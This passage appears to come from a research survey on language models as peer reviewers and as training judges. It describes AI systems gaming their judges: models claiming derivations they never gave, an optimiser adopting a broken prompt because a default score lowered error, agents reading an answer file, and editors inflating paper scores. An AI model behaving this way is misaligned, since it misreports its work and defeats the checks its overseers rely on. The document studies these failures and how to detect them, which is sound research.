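| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.239 | 0.353 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.180 | 0.292 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.173 | 0.295 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Human reviewers | 0.264 | – | 0.25 | – |
| Always 2.5 | – | – | 0.68 | – |

Several models' scores correlate with human reviewers' scores almost as well as human reviewers' scores correlate with each other, or slightly better, but this is a low standard. The correlation between two human reviewers is 0.264, so one reviewer's score accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other's. If each human score were the paper's true quality plus independent noise, a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of about 0.51 (the square root of 0.264) with a single reviewer, far higher than any model's.

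The comparison also favours the models because Hatzel and colleagues measured each model's score against the closest human score for the paper, and a model is more likely to be close to one of several scores than to a single score. The models had little of this advantage on rejected papers because most had only one review. On those papers, the models' correlations averaged between 0.04 and 0.19 across prompts, compared with 0.41 for people. But the human figure comes from only 26 papers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.69.

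The models look worse on average error. Averaged over prompts, all six had a larger error than a program that gave every paper a score of 2.5. Even with its best prompt, GPT-OSS-120B did only slightly better than that program, with an average error of 0.65 compared with 0.68. The program had an advantage, though, because its score was chosen with the average human score already known.

The human error of 0.25 is probably too low to be a fair standard. It seems to measure how far each reviewer's score is from an average that includes that score. If a paper has two reviews, this halves the apparent gap between them, and if it has only one, the error is zero. That would explain why the human error on rejected papers is only 0.04.

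In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested a coarser kind of agreement by comparing models' scores with the decisions on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. The conference had selected 100 of them for talks, accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all tended to give accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. None of them scored the talks significantly higher than the posters, although human reviewers did. But the human reviewers had an advantage in this test because their scores had helped decide which papers became talks.

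### Different scores for the same paper

Hatzel and colleagues ran four of their models three times with each prompt. The average results hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for both correlation and error. But for 40.5% of individual papers, at least one of the three scores differed from the others, and for 22.1% the gap was more than half a point.

Individual verdicts can therefore vary a good deal by chance even when the average is stable, because the increases and decreases cancel out. An organiser comparing one year's submissions with the last could ignore this variation, but it matters to an author whose paper drops from 3 to 2 on a second run. Changing the prompt could also shift the same model's average error by up to about 0.25, and no prompt was best for every model.

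### Editing papers to raise the score

Hatzel and colleagues then tested whether an author could raise a paper's score by revising it in response to automated reviews. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and then, acting as the author, proposed an edit in response. Another copy of the model checked that the edit was of a permitted type and matched the text it was meant to replace. The process ran for ten rounds.

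One version of the editing prompt allowed only superficial changes, a default version neither encouraged nor prohibited deeper ones, and an adversarial version allowed the model to invent evidence. As a control, the reviewer scored the unedited papers the same number of times. The table compares the final score with the first.

| Editing | Lower score | Same score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
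| None | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Default | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Superficial only | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% |

Superficial editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any edits. Editing therefore increased the share that rose by about 9 percentage points, and it reduced the share that fell by about 6. The average gain was statistically significant but small, at 0.20 standard deviations. Rejected papers gained more, at 0.32 standard deviations, and 42% of them scored higher.

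Allowing the adversarial editor to invent evidence did not make it more effective. It mostly added descriptions of new experiments or comparisons and seldom fabricated specific results. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training may have restrained the model, or that the reviewer noticed that the additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

Some of the higher scores may have been deserved. The superficial edits mainly clarified and reorganised the text, but some may also have weakened overclaims, which would justify a higher score. Separating the effect of weaker claims from that of clearer presentation would take controlled rewrites that keep every claim equally strong. No people reviewed the edited papers, and since the same model was both editor and reviewer, the edits might not raise another reviewer's scores.

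### Agreement on whether the methods support a claim

*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan, 2026) compared reviewers' criticisms instead of their scores. It used GPT-4o to extract claims of novelty from a paper's introduction, find support for them in the methods section, and then write comments grouped under novelty, methodology, clarity and other issues.

One paper claimed the "first scalable and reliable method" for automatically generating training data that teaches models to follow instructions. GPT-4o found the passage describing the method, in which a model writes small programs to check whether an answer follows the instruction. Its review described the method as scalable but noted that similar checks already existed in programming research. A human reviewer had raised much the same doubt about novelty.

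This agreement concerns the word "first". The methods section can show that the authors built what they describe, but judging whether the method is reliable requires the results. For the car-repair paper, such a system could confirm, without checking the rates of harmful answers, that the team fine-tuned a model on bad advice. The task's name, "intra-paper claim verification", suggests a broader check than the system performs.

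Four scientists rated how well the system's comments matched the human reviews of 20 papers, on a scale from 1 (completely different concerns) to 5 (the same concerns). The average was 3.29, where 3 means the system captured about half of the human concerns. Raters with more reviewing experience gave an average of 3.75 and the others 2.83. This gap makes it unclear how much the reviews agreed.

For each paper, the raters also saw a mismatched review, which the system had written about a different paper, and they did not know which review was which. This is a good control for generic complaints, but Ballakuraya and colleagues do not report the ratings of the mismatched reviews. A score of 3.29 would be fairly impressive if the mismatched reviews averaged 1.5, but would mean very little if they averaged 3.

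### Why text similarity is a poor measure of agreement

Because human ratings are expensive, Ballakuraya and colleagues also tried two automatic measures. Sentence-BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and compares two vectors a and b by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Human and automated comments had an average similarity of 0.63 on novelty, 0.51 on methodology, 0.47 on clarity and 0.42 on other issues. Only the novelty figure was significantly above the team's chosen threshold of 0.50, but 0.50 has no fixed meaning on this scale. A better threshold would be the similarity between two human reviews of the same paper.

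The paper's abstract attributes an effect size of 1.17 for novelty to human evaluation, but that number comes from the automated Sentence-BERT comparison with 0.50.

The other measure, BERTScore, compares texts word by word, taking context into account. For all 20 papers, it scored the matching automated review higher than the mismatched one. BERTScore can therefore distinguish reviews of different papers, which is easy when one paper is about translation and the other about images, but this result doesn't show that the automated and human reviews reached the same verdict.

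The sentences "the results support the claim that fine-tuning makes models harmful" and "the results do not support the claim that fine-tuning makes models harmful" share almost every word and would usually get a high similarity score, but they contradict each other. "Please repeat this on a second model" makes nearly the same criticism as the negative sentence in quite different words. A useful test would pair each human review with another review of the same paper that reaches the opposite verdict. Ballakuraya and colleagues also don't report a correlation between the automatic scores and their raters' scores, which would be the most direct evidence that the measures work.

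A language model that compares individual points can at least take the word "not" into account. Hatzel and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B this way and found that GPT-5.4 mentioned 48% of the weaknesses people had raised in accepted papers and 54% of those in rejected ones. Both figures are higher than the 34% overlap between the NeurIPS committees, but the papers and matching rules differed, and longer lists of complaints produce more matches. Hatzel and colleagues also did not check Qwen's matches against human judgement.

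Models may also weigh problems differently than people do. In the ICLR comparison by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, models more often flagged missing comparisons with earlier methods, while people more often flagged the cost of computing. If both criticisms of a paper are correct, the difference is useful because its authors learn about two problems instead of one.

### Which reviews editors prefer

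People can prefer an automated review even when it makes different points from a human one. King and Worthington tested this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The reviews came from rapidPeer, a service based at Harvard that pays academics to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality.

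Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a longer prompt and web searches. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the human and automated reviews and, according to Times Higher Education, rated the automated review better overall in every pair. Three former journal editors who compared ten randomly chosen pairs preferred the automated review 87% of the time.

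If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements. Treating these as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 95%, but the uncertainty is larger than that because the three editors judged the same ten pairs. The result is still good evidence that these editors liked the automated reviews, but much weaker evidence about academic reviewing in general.

GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than the larger sample suggests, because language models can favour text that other models wrote. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the style of the automated ones. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers, and report that the automated reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. Of their results, this comes closest to showing which reviewer is right, although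 a review can avoid incorrect statements and still miss the paper's main overclaim.

The instructions also suited a model well, because reviewers had to be comprehensive and helpful and not concentrate on whether a particular journal should publish the paper. A long, orderly list of suggestions meets those requirements, but an editor deciding whether to publish the car-repair paper might prefer a single sentence explaining that the results do not support a harmful goal.

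By contrast, King and Worthington cite a study of reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, which found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know which reviews were automated rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

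These results needn't contradict one another, because the studies used different models, fields and measures. The *BMJ Open* comparison measured how detailed and varied the reviewers' points were, while King and Worthington asked which review was better. Researchers could resolve the difference by having the newer models review the *BMJ Open* articles and applying both measures.

### Automated reviews at AAAI-26

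*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, in which the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled automated review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check mathematics. It then combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft and wrote a final version. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each.

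Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated their agreement with statements about that review on a scale from −2 to 2. Automated reviews scored 0.67 higher than human ones on identifying technical errors. Respondents also rated them 0.22 higher on containing technical errors and 0.38 higher on overemphasising minor issues.

These results are compatible, because a reviewer that raises more objections will tend to find more real errors and also make more mistakes. But the survey only measures authors' opinions, because nobody checked their answers against the papers. An author who wrongly rejects a valid objection will report it as the reviewer's error.

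Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews were automated. They returned about 2,000 questionnaires on automated reviews, so the answers cover at most 9% of the papers. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of automated ones. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, this imbalance alone would make the human reviews look worse. Authors may also have been kinder to the automated reviews because those could not recommend rejection. The differences between ratings of human and automated reviews were consistently larger among authors than among committee members, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

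The committee members' answers suggest that the automated reviews were a useful addition. Of those who responded, 47% agreed that the automated review raised a concern a person would have had trouble finding, and 49% agreed that it missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% agreed that it changed their view of the paper, while 56% disagreed.

Biswas and colleagues tested accuracy directly by planting 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, while the same model with a single prompt found 43%. The full system found 76% of the errors in correctness and 75% of those in evaluations, the category closest to whether the experiments are sufficient. These figures measure recall and don't account for false alarms.

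Errors in a paper's significance were the hardest to find, with a recall of 45%. The stage that looked specifically for them had found 53%, so the system lost some correct objections when it combined its findings into one review.

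## Training a writer against a language-model judge

Developers can use a language-model judge to train a reviewer to write better reviews, or to train a writer to produce papers that score well. If the judge overlooks some kind of overclaim, a reviewer trained on its verdicts will probably overlook it too, but a writer will learn to produce it. Success in training reviewers is therefore weak evidence that training a writer on their scores is safe.

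### Rewards for reviewers

Both kinds of training use reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a reviewer, an obvious reward is agreement with people. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, calculated one from the gap between the model's score for a paper and the average human score:

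rating reward = exp(−(model's score − average human score)² ÷ (2σ²))

An exact match earns a reward of 1, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the gap grows. Many of the papers had average scores between 5 and 6, so a model could do fairly well by giving every paper about a 6. When the team skipped a preliminary round of fine-tuning, the model's scores all ended up around 6. The team therefore kept that round and trained on fewer papers with middling scores and more with very high or low ones.

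The reviews were too generic with this reward alone, so Zeng and colleagues added a second language model as a judge. It compares each review with a reference review of the same paper and gives 1 point if it rates the new one higher. Factual accuracy is only one of several criteria for this comparison, along with detail and clarity.

ProReviewer, which keeps a log of a paper's claims, also earns a reward for scoring close to the human average. This reward is lenient, since a score two points off on a scale from 1 to 10 still earns 0.78 out of 1. But Fang and colleagues also rewarded grounding, which means criticizing specific content in the paper. A language model judges grounding, and a program deducts a point whenever the reviewer cites a log entry that does not exist or tries to finish before reading every main section.

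Fang and colleagues then had two people audit 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews. The log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. In some errors, ProReviewer read the wrong row or column of a table. In others, it recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, left human scores out of the reward because the available ones were usually given after the authors had replied, and may no longer match the original criticisms. The reward instead measures how closely a generated review resembles a human review of the same paper. A program also checks the generated review's format, length, number of literature searches and references. If any reference does not match a paper that the reviewer found in its searches, the whole review loses a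 point.

| Reviewer | Reward for matching people | Reward for grounding |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewRL | Closeness to the average human score | No separate reward, but the judge considers factual accuracy |
| ProReviewer | Closeness to the average human score | Criticisms tied to specific content, and log entries that exist |
| InternReviewer | Similarity to a human review | References that match papers found in its searches |

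The check on references worked well. On a scale where −1 is the worst score, InternReviewer scored 0.86 for avoiding invented references, compared with −0.82 for the model it started from. But the program confirms only that the cited paper exists and that the reviewer retrieved it, not that the paper supports the criticism.

Other developers have made the reward more specific. *REM-CTX* (2026) gives equal weight to the review's overall quality, its format, how well its comments correspond to the paper's figures, and how well they correspond to information about novelty. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains a reviewer to write one point at a time and rewards each point separately, so a strong criticism doesn't necessarily raise the reward for weak ones in the same review.

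None of the three rewards in the table depends on whether the reviewer finds a known overclaim.

### CycleResearcher and later systems

CycleResearcher (2024) is an early example of a writer trained on a reviewer's score. Its reward comes from a model called CycleReviewer.

According to *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), CycleResearcher's papers had an average quality score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted conference papers. These scores are good evidence of quality only if they come from reviewers that were not used to train CycleResearcher. Otherwise, they may show only that it learned to score well with those reviewers.

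The reward also seems to have been a poor test of reasoning. Fang and colleagues trained their own version of CycleReviewer on newer reviews, using the small model Qwen3-8B. Its scores on ordinary papers were about 1.4 points from the human average on a ten-point scale. When papers contained planted errors, its reviews mentioned only 2% of them. The original CycleReviewer might do better, but training a writer against a reviewer like this one would do very little to discourage such errors.

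Several systems from 2026 use reviews to revise a paper instead of retraining the writer. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a bioinformatics system that runs for up to 60 rounds by default. In each round, it finds the paper's lowest-scoring quality and chooses an action to improve it. It adds statistics from a file of validated results if the problem is soundness, and rewrites the prose if the problem is presentation.

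In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) had six model reviewers assess a paper separately, question one another and vote. The reviewers' feedback contained fewer comments than that of competing methods, and it improved papers from two automated research systems according to both automatic and human evaluations.

This kind of revision does not change the writer's weights, so a trick that works on one paper does not automatically carry over to the next. But a system that keeps revising until the score rises can still select confident wording over better evidence.

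### Answers that praise themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small language models to answer questions rather than write papers. Their study is the closest direct evidence of what training does to a writer. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. For example, an answer to a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7. A judge, Qwen3-32B, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, without giving reasons. The reward is the points earned divided by the total available.

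Before reinforcement learning, the baseline model was trained on complete answers from a larger model, which was given the rubric and instructed to maximise the score without mentioning it. During reinforcement learning on science questions, the baseline's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric. After 600 steps, a search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of the answers.

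One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state of a system, for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The model gave no derivation but wrote that it had given one, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer a perfect score. A model prepared differently gave an answer with actual formulas, which scored 0.648.

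Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for unsupported assertions. The average score for all the answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57.

In a second run, the teacher had no instruction to maximise the score, and the model used a different trick. It wrote outlines that told the reader what a good answer should include. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it advised giving a numerical example but did not give one, and the judge still awarded the answer all 30 points.

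| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying answers from a teacher told to maximise the score | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Copying answers from a teacher not told to do so | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The second run lasted longer (896 steps), and its flagging rule looks for lists of instructions, so it can also catch legitimate advice. Wang and colleagues propose on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answer while a teacher that sees the rubric supplies probabilities for each next word. The model never copies a complete answer from the teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the baseline picked up self-praise from the teacher's answers and that reinforcement learning then amplified it. They could test this by removing the self-praise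 from those answers and repeating the training.

Falsely stating that an answer contains a full derivation is an overclaim, since the derivation would have to be in the same text. A paper could overclaim in a similar way with a sentence such as "we carefully rule out alternative explanations". It is unknown whether a judge of papers would reward that sentence as readily, because it may have different instructions and much more text to check.

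The regrading also shows that the judge could recognise many of the empty assertions once instructed to look for them. But the team wrote those instructions after discovering the trick and did not report a new training run that used them to set the reward. Training against the stricter judge might produce honest answers or a new trick.

The training produced improvements as well as tricks. In a separate comparison on science questions, which used a different judge and the stricter rules, reinforcement learning raised the 3-billion-parameter baseline's score from 0.606 to 0.682. A developer who saw only this improvement could easily miss the growing number of empty assertions.

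### When overclaiming pays

Suppose a model in training is writing up the car-repair experiment. It can report that fine-tuning raised this model's rate of harmful answers, or it can overclaim and write that "fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful". Compared with the accurate sentence, the overclaim gains G in reward if the judge misses it and costs P if the judge catches it. If the judge's recall is r, the average effect on the reward is:

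(1 − r) × G − r × P

Overclaiming therefore pays whenever:

P < G × (1 − r) ÷ r

At 35% recall, the average for overclaims in the text of MathErrataBench papers, overclaiming raises the writer's expected reward unless the penalty for a caught overclaim, P, is at least 1.86 times the gain from an uncaught one, G. At 74%, GPT-6 Astra's recall on the same overclaims, the threshold falls to 0.35G. If the judge only withholds the gain, so that P is zero, overclaiming still raises the expected reward unless the judge catches every case.

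Both recall figures come from papers whose writers were not trained against these judges. Such training would probably lower recall. Suppose a writer makes two kinds of overclaim equally often, and the judge catches 90% of abstracts that give a different number from the table but only 10% of claims that go beyond the models tested. Recall is 50% overall, so a penalty of 2G is enough to make overclaiming lower the reward on average. But the average effect is −1.7G for the wrong numbers and +0.7G for the broad claims, so training will discourage the wrong numbers and encourage the broad claims. Once only broad claims remain, recall is 10%, and the penalty would have to be at least 9G to stop rewarding them.

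The developer can't simply choose an enormous penalty, because judges also object to sound claims. Suppose the car-repair team really has tested enough models to support the broad sentence, and the judge wrongly objects to such sentences at a rate f. If the supported version also gains G when the judge accepts it, making the claim is worthwhile only if:

P < G × (1 − f) ÷ f

The penalty has to be high enough to discourage overclaims but low enough to leave a reason for making bold claims that are true.

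| Recall | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Lowest penalty that deters overclaims | Highest penalty that leaves sound bold claims worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 30% | 0.35G | 2.33G |
| 35% | 10% | 1.86G | 9G |
| 35% | 30% | 1.86G | 2.33G |
| 10% | 10% | 9G | 9G |

No penalty works in the last row, because the judge flags sound claims as often as overclaims. Even a penalty between the two limits can remove most of the incentive to do better research. With 35% recall, a 30% false-alarm rate and a penalty of 2G, a sound bold claim earns an average of only 0.1G. The writer would have little reason to run experiments on three more models when it could weaken the sentence instead, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues tended to do.

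Nobody knows which row applies to a leading model that judges empirical papers. Astra's 74% comes from mathematics papers, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### When a higher score means better research

A second calculation shows how much quality improves when a developer selects papers by their score. Suppose that:

score = quality + presentation effect

The presentation effect is everything in the score that does not reflect quality, such as the judge's liking for confident prose. Assume for now that quality and the presentation effect are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected quality of a paper then rises in a straight line with its score, and the slope is:

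variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of presentation effect)

This is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If selection raises the average score by 1 point, average quality rises by this share of a point, and the presentation effect accounts for the rest.

For example, suppose the variance of quality is 1 and that of the presentation effect is 3, so quality accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 2. If a developer generates eight papers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 2.85 points above average. Only about 0.71 of those points will come from quality, and the other 2.14 will come from presentation.

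Now suppose the eight papers are rewrites of one paper with the same content and equally strong claims. Their quality is the same, so the variance in quality is zero, and the share is too. The best-scoring version may be 2 or 3 points above average, but its research is no better than the others'. A developer could estimate the size of this presentation effect by having the judge score such rewrites and measuring how much the scores vary.

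Many reinforcement learning methods compare several outputs for the same prompt. Wang and colleagues, for instance, sampled eight answers to each question. If a writer produces eight write-ups of one finished experiment, they will differ mainly in presentation and in how strongly they state their claims. A judge that is poor at detecting overclaims will reward mostly presentation. If the model also designs and runs the experiments, the eight papers can differ in the quality of their research, and training can select for that as well.

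Averaging several reviews reduces only the random part of the presentation effect. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) combines five reviews and matched conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for people. Combining reviews makes a lucky high score less likely, but if confident prose raises all five scores, it also raises their average.

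Real papers may also violate the independence assumption. Selecting on the score improves quality by more than the formula predicts if good researchers tend to write well, and by less if overclaims raise the score and lower the quality. If this negative covariance is larger in size than the variance of quality, selecting higher scores makes the papers worse.

### Checking each claim separately

One proposed remedy is to have the judge check individual claims instead of scoring the whole paper. The best evidence for it concerns novelty. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading models whether various research questions had already been studied. One question was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that this had been substantially studied, but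 the paper it cited had tested different privacy settings and used far more of each person's history. When Zyskind gave the same model the same papers and asked for a separate yes-or-no judgment, it answered no.

Three of the models also checked their own statements about cited papers, one paper at a time and usually with the full text. They rejected 120 of 138 statements that overstated how much of a question a paper answered (87% recall) and wrongly rejected 15 of 245 correct ones (a 6% false-alarm rate). If G is the reward for an accepted claim, then at those rates any penalty for a rejected claim between 0.15G and about 15G would discourage overclaims and still leave sound claims worthwhile.

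This range is probably too optimistic for a writer model being trained against the checks. Zyskind did not train any model against them, so no model had learned to write statements that would pass. GPT-6 Astra labeled the statements correct or incorrect, and the two groups came from different sets of questions. The checks also compared a research question with another paper, which may be easier than deciding whether a paper's own experiments support a broad conclusion.

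A system's final answer may not plainly state what its checks found. In separate judgments, Astra correctly classified 98% of 40 questions from newly accepted papers as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Zyskind then used a fixed template that gives the separate judgment first and explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, which raised the share of plain answers to 95%. In a related test where all six models read the same papers, asking them to begin with their judgment raised the share only from 52% to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

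A developer who uses claim checks as a reward should calculate it directly from the individual verdicts, because a model that first turns them into a general review may soften or omit the most important one. A more capable model might not help, since across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers.

### Mechanical checks with a veto

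How persuasive a text sounds has no effect on a program that follows fixed rules. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, recommends accepting a change only if it passes both mechanical checks of this kind and the language-model judge. The paper is one engineer's report on systems that repeatedly rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment, not an experiment on training.

In one case, the system was trying to improve a prompt for rating code from 1 to 5. It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable ratings. The software then filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was closer to the reference ratings than many of the judge's earlier scores, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. Checking that the output still contained ratings would have prevented this.

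Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds, six of them because performance had dropped. The count includes the placeholder case, although according to the paper the system accepted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. Wahi did not run a comparison without the checks, so the count does not show how much the checks improved the final prompts.

Mechanical checks are weakest against the kind of reward hacking most similar to overclaiming. In another of Wahi's cases, the system learned to begin every explanation with terms that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not get better at finding defects. Wahi lists a mitigation for the judge's leniency, but describes it as partial and unmeasured.

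A program could require every number in a paper's abstract to match the results file, and running the code could test whether that file is right. Neither check would show whether a result from one model supports a claim about models in general. Requiring a quotation doesn't solve much by itself either. When Wang and colleagues regraded the self-praising answers, giving the judge stricter instructions lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it only slightly more, to 0.404.

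Wahi also recommends canary cases, test cases that no system can pass without cheating. One accidental canary exposed agents that had found a file of correct answers. They appeared to pass all 47 contract cases, but their pass rate was 68.1% once they lost access to the file. A developer training a writer could include experiments whose data show no effect. If the writer keeps earning top scores for reporting positive findings from them, the reward is faulty.

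### Judges kept out of training

A developer can also detect reward hacking by scoring the writer's papers with a second judge that isn't used in training. If the two judges have independent presentation effects, the second judge's average score should rise only as much as quality does. In the example above, the training judge's score rose by 2.85 points, while the second judge's should rise by about 0.71, the increase in quality. The developer could compare the two increases to estimate how much of the training judge's increase comes from better papers.

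InternReviewer's results show why this comparison is useful, although the model being trained was a reviewer, not a writer. On the similarity measure used in its reward, it scored −0.91, ahead of GPT-5.2 at −2.05. On a similarity measure that was not part of the reward, it scored 0.90, behind GPT-5.2 at 0.95. The model it started from had scored 0.79 on this second measure, so some of the improvement carried over, but the lead over GPT-5.2 did not. Both measures compare the model's reviews with human reviews, so missing a problem that the human reviewers also missed would not lower its score on either.

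Keeping some test cases out of training does not replace a second judge. In Wahi's largest test, a round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the cases used for improvement and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases. This is reasonable evidence that the system had not just memorised the cases. But the same judge scored both groups, so a trick that works on that judge in every case, such as opening with terms that it scores highly, would raise both pass rates.

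A second judge will fail to catch the same trick if it shares the first one's weakness, which is more likely when both were trained on similar data. It also stops being independent if developers use its scores to decide which version of the writer to keep, because they are then also selecting for presentation that raises its scores. They could instead have experts grade a random sample of papers from each version, including papers that both judges scored highly.

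## Models of authors and automated reviewers adapting to each other

The calculations about training a writer assumed that the judge stays the same. At a conference both sides can change, because authors learn what gets papers accepted and reviewers decide how much checking is worth their time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a sequence in which papers take less effort to write, reviewing comes under strain, conferences automate more of it, and authors learn to exploit the automated reviewers' predictable behavior. Two papers model parts of this sequence with equations. Neither fits its equations to data, so the results show only what would happen under certain assumptions.

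### When the proxy pays better than the work

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models how a paper's score, S, depends on its scientific value, T. With probability q, reviewers verify the paper and base the score on T. Otherwise they judge a proxy that is easier to assess, such as polished prose or a small gain on a benchmark, and the score is T + Δ, where Δ is an error that averages zero across papers and is unrelated to T.

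The chance of verification depends on how much checking reviewers can do:

Λ = R × C ÷ B

q = 1 if Λ is at most 1, and 1 ÷ Λ otherwise

R is the number of claims arriving in a given period, C is the effort needed to produce decisive evidence about one claim, and B is how much of this checking the community can do in that period. If reviewers can only just keep up and the number of claims then doubles, q falls from 1 to 0.5. A test that takes little effort but settles little still has a high C, because the model divides the effort a test takes by how decisive it is.

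You and colleagues measure the health of a conference by the correlation between scores and scientific value:

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

Here r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. With q at 0.5 and r at 5, the values in the paper's citation example, the correlation is 0.67. But this formula describes a score that blends verification and proxy judgment for every paper. If reviewers instead verify half of the papers and skip the rest, as the model assumes, the formula no longer has a square and the correlation is 0.53. The formula therefore overstates how effective partial checking would be.

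Authors enter through a second equation. Each has one unit of effort and puts a share e into the work and the rest into the proxy. The car-repair team, for example, could test more models or make the abstract more convincing. Its payoff is:

payoff = f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)

The function f(e) is the return on better work, which rises with effort at a decreasing rate. The number γ is the return on proxy effort when nobody verifies the paper.

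Suppose the team moves a small amount of effort, h, from the abstract to the experiments. It gains about f′(e) × h, where f′(e) is the slope of f, and loses (1 − q) × γ × h. The move pays only if f′(e) is greater than (1 − q) × γ. Because returns diminish, the slope is steepest at e = 0, when the team is doing no real work. If the move doesn't pay even there, it never pays, and the team does best by putting everything into the proxy:

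(1 − q) × γ ≥ f′(0)

You et al. call this collapse "a mathematical inevitability" if claims multiply and imitation gets easier while checking capacity stays fixed. Growth in claims alone is not enough. The left side can never exceed γ because q cannot fall below zero, so if γ is smaller than f′(0), authors keep doing some real work even when nobody checks anything. Collapse therefore requires γ to pass f′(0), and nobody has measured either quantity.

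The paper also warns that scores can stay correlated with scientific value after authors have stopped working to produce it. This follows from leaving out a connection between the model's two equations. The formula for the correlation does not include effort, so a collapse in effort cannot change the result. The model also does not include time, so it gives poor support for calling prestige a "lagging indicator".

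You and colleagues describe the numbers in their examples as illustrations, not estimates, but propose ways to measure the main quantities. For instance, an audit could rerun published experiments. The spread of the rerun results would approximate the variance of T, and the spread of the differences between reported and rerun results would approximate the variance of Δ.

They would count the model as wrong or incomplete if scores kept tracking scientific value in a field with high Λ and high r. This test has a loophole, because they suggest that such a field might have strong replication habits, which make its evidence more decisive and so lower Λ. A cleaner test would announce a higher audit rate to a random half of authors before they start their experiments. If those authors did no more real work than the others, the effort equation would be wrong.

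### Authors and reviewers who copy what pays

Reviewers make no choices in that model, but they do in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on easily checked signs of merit. People and machines can follow any of these strategies. Acceptance-oriented research need not involve overclaiming, but a team is following that strategy if it writes "makes models harmful" because reviewers like broad conclusions.

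An author's payoff is the benefit of acceptance times its probability, minus the cost of the research. Liu and colleagues illustrate the model with a benefit of 1 and these values:

| Strategy | Cost | Accepted by careful reviewers | Payoff | Accepted by proxy reviewers | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
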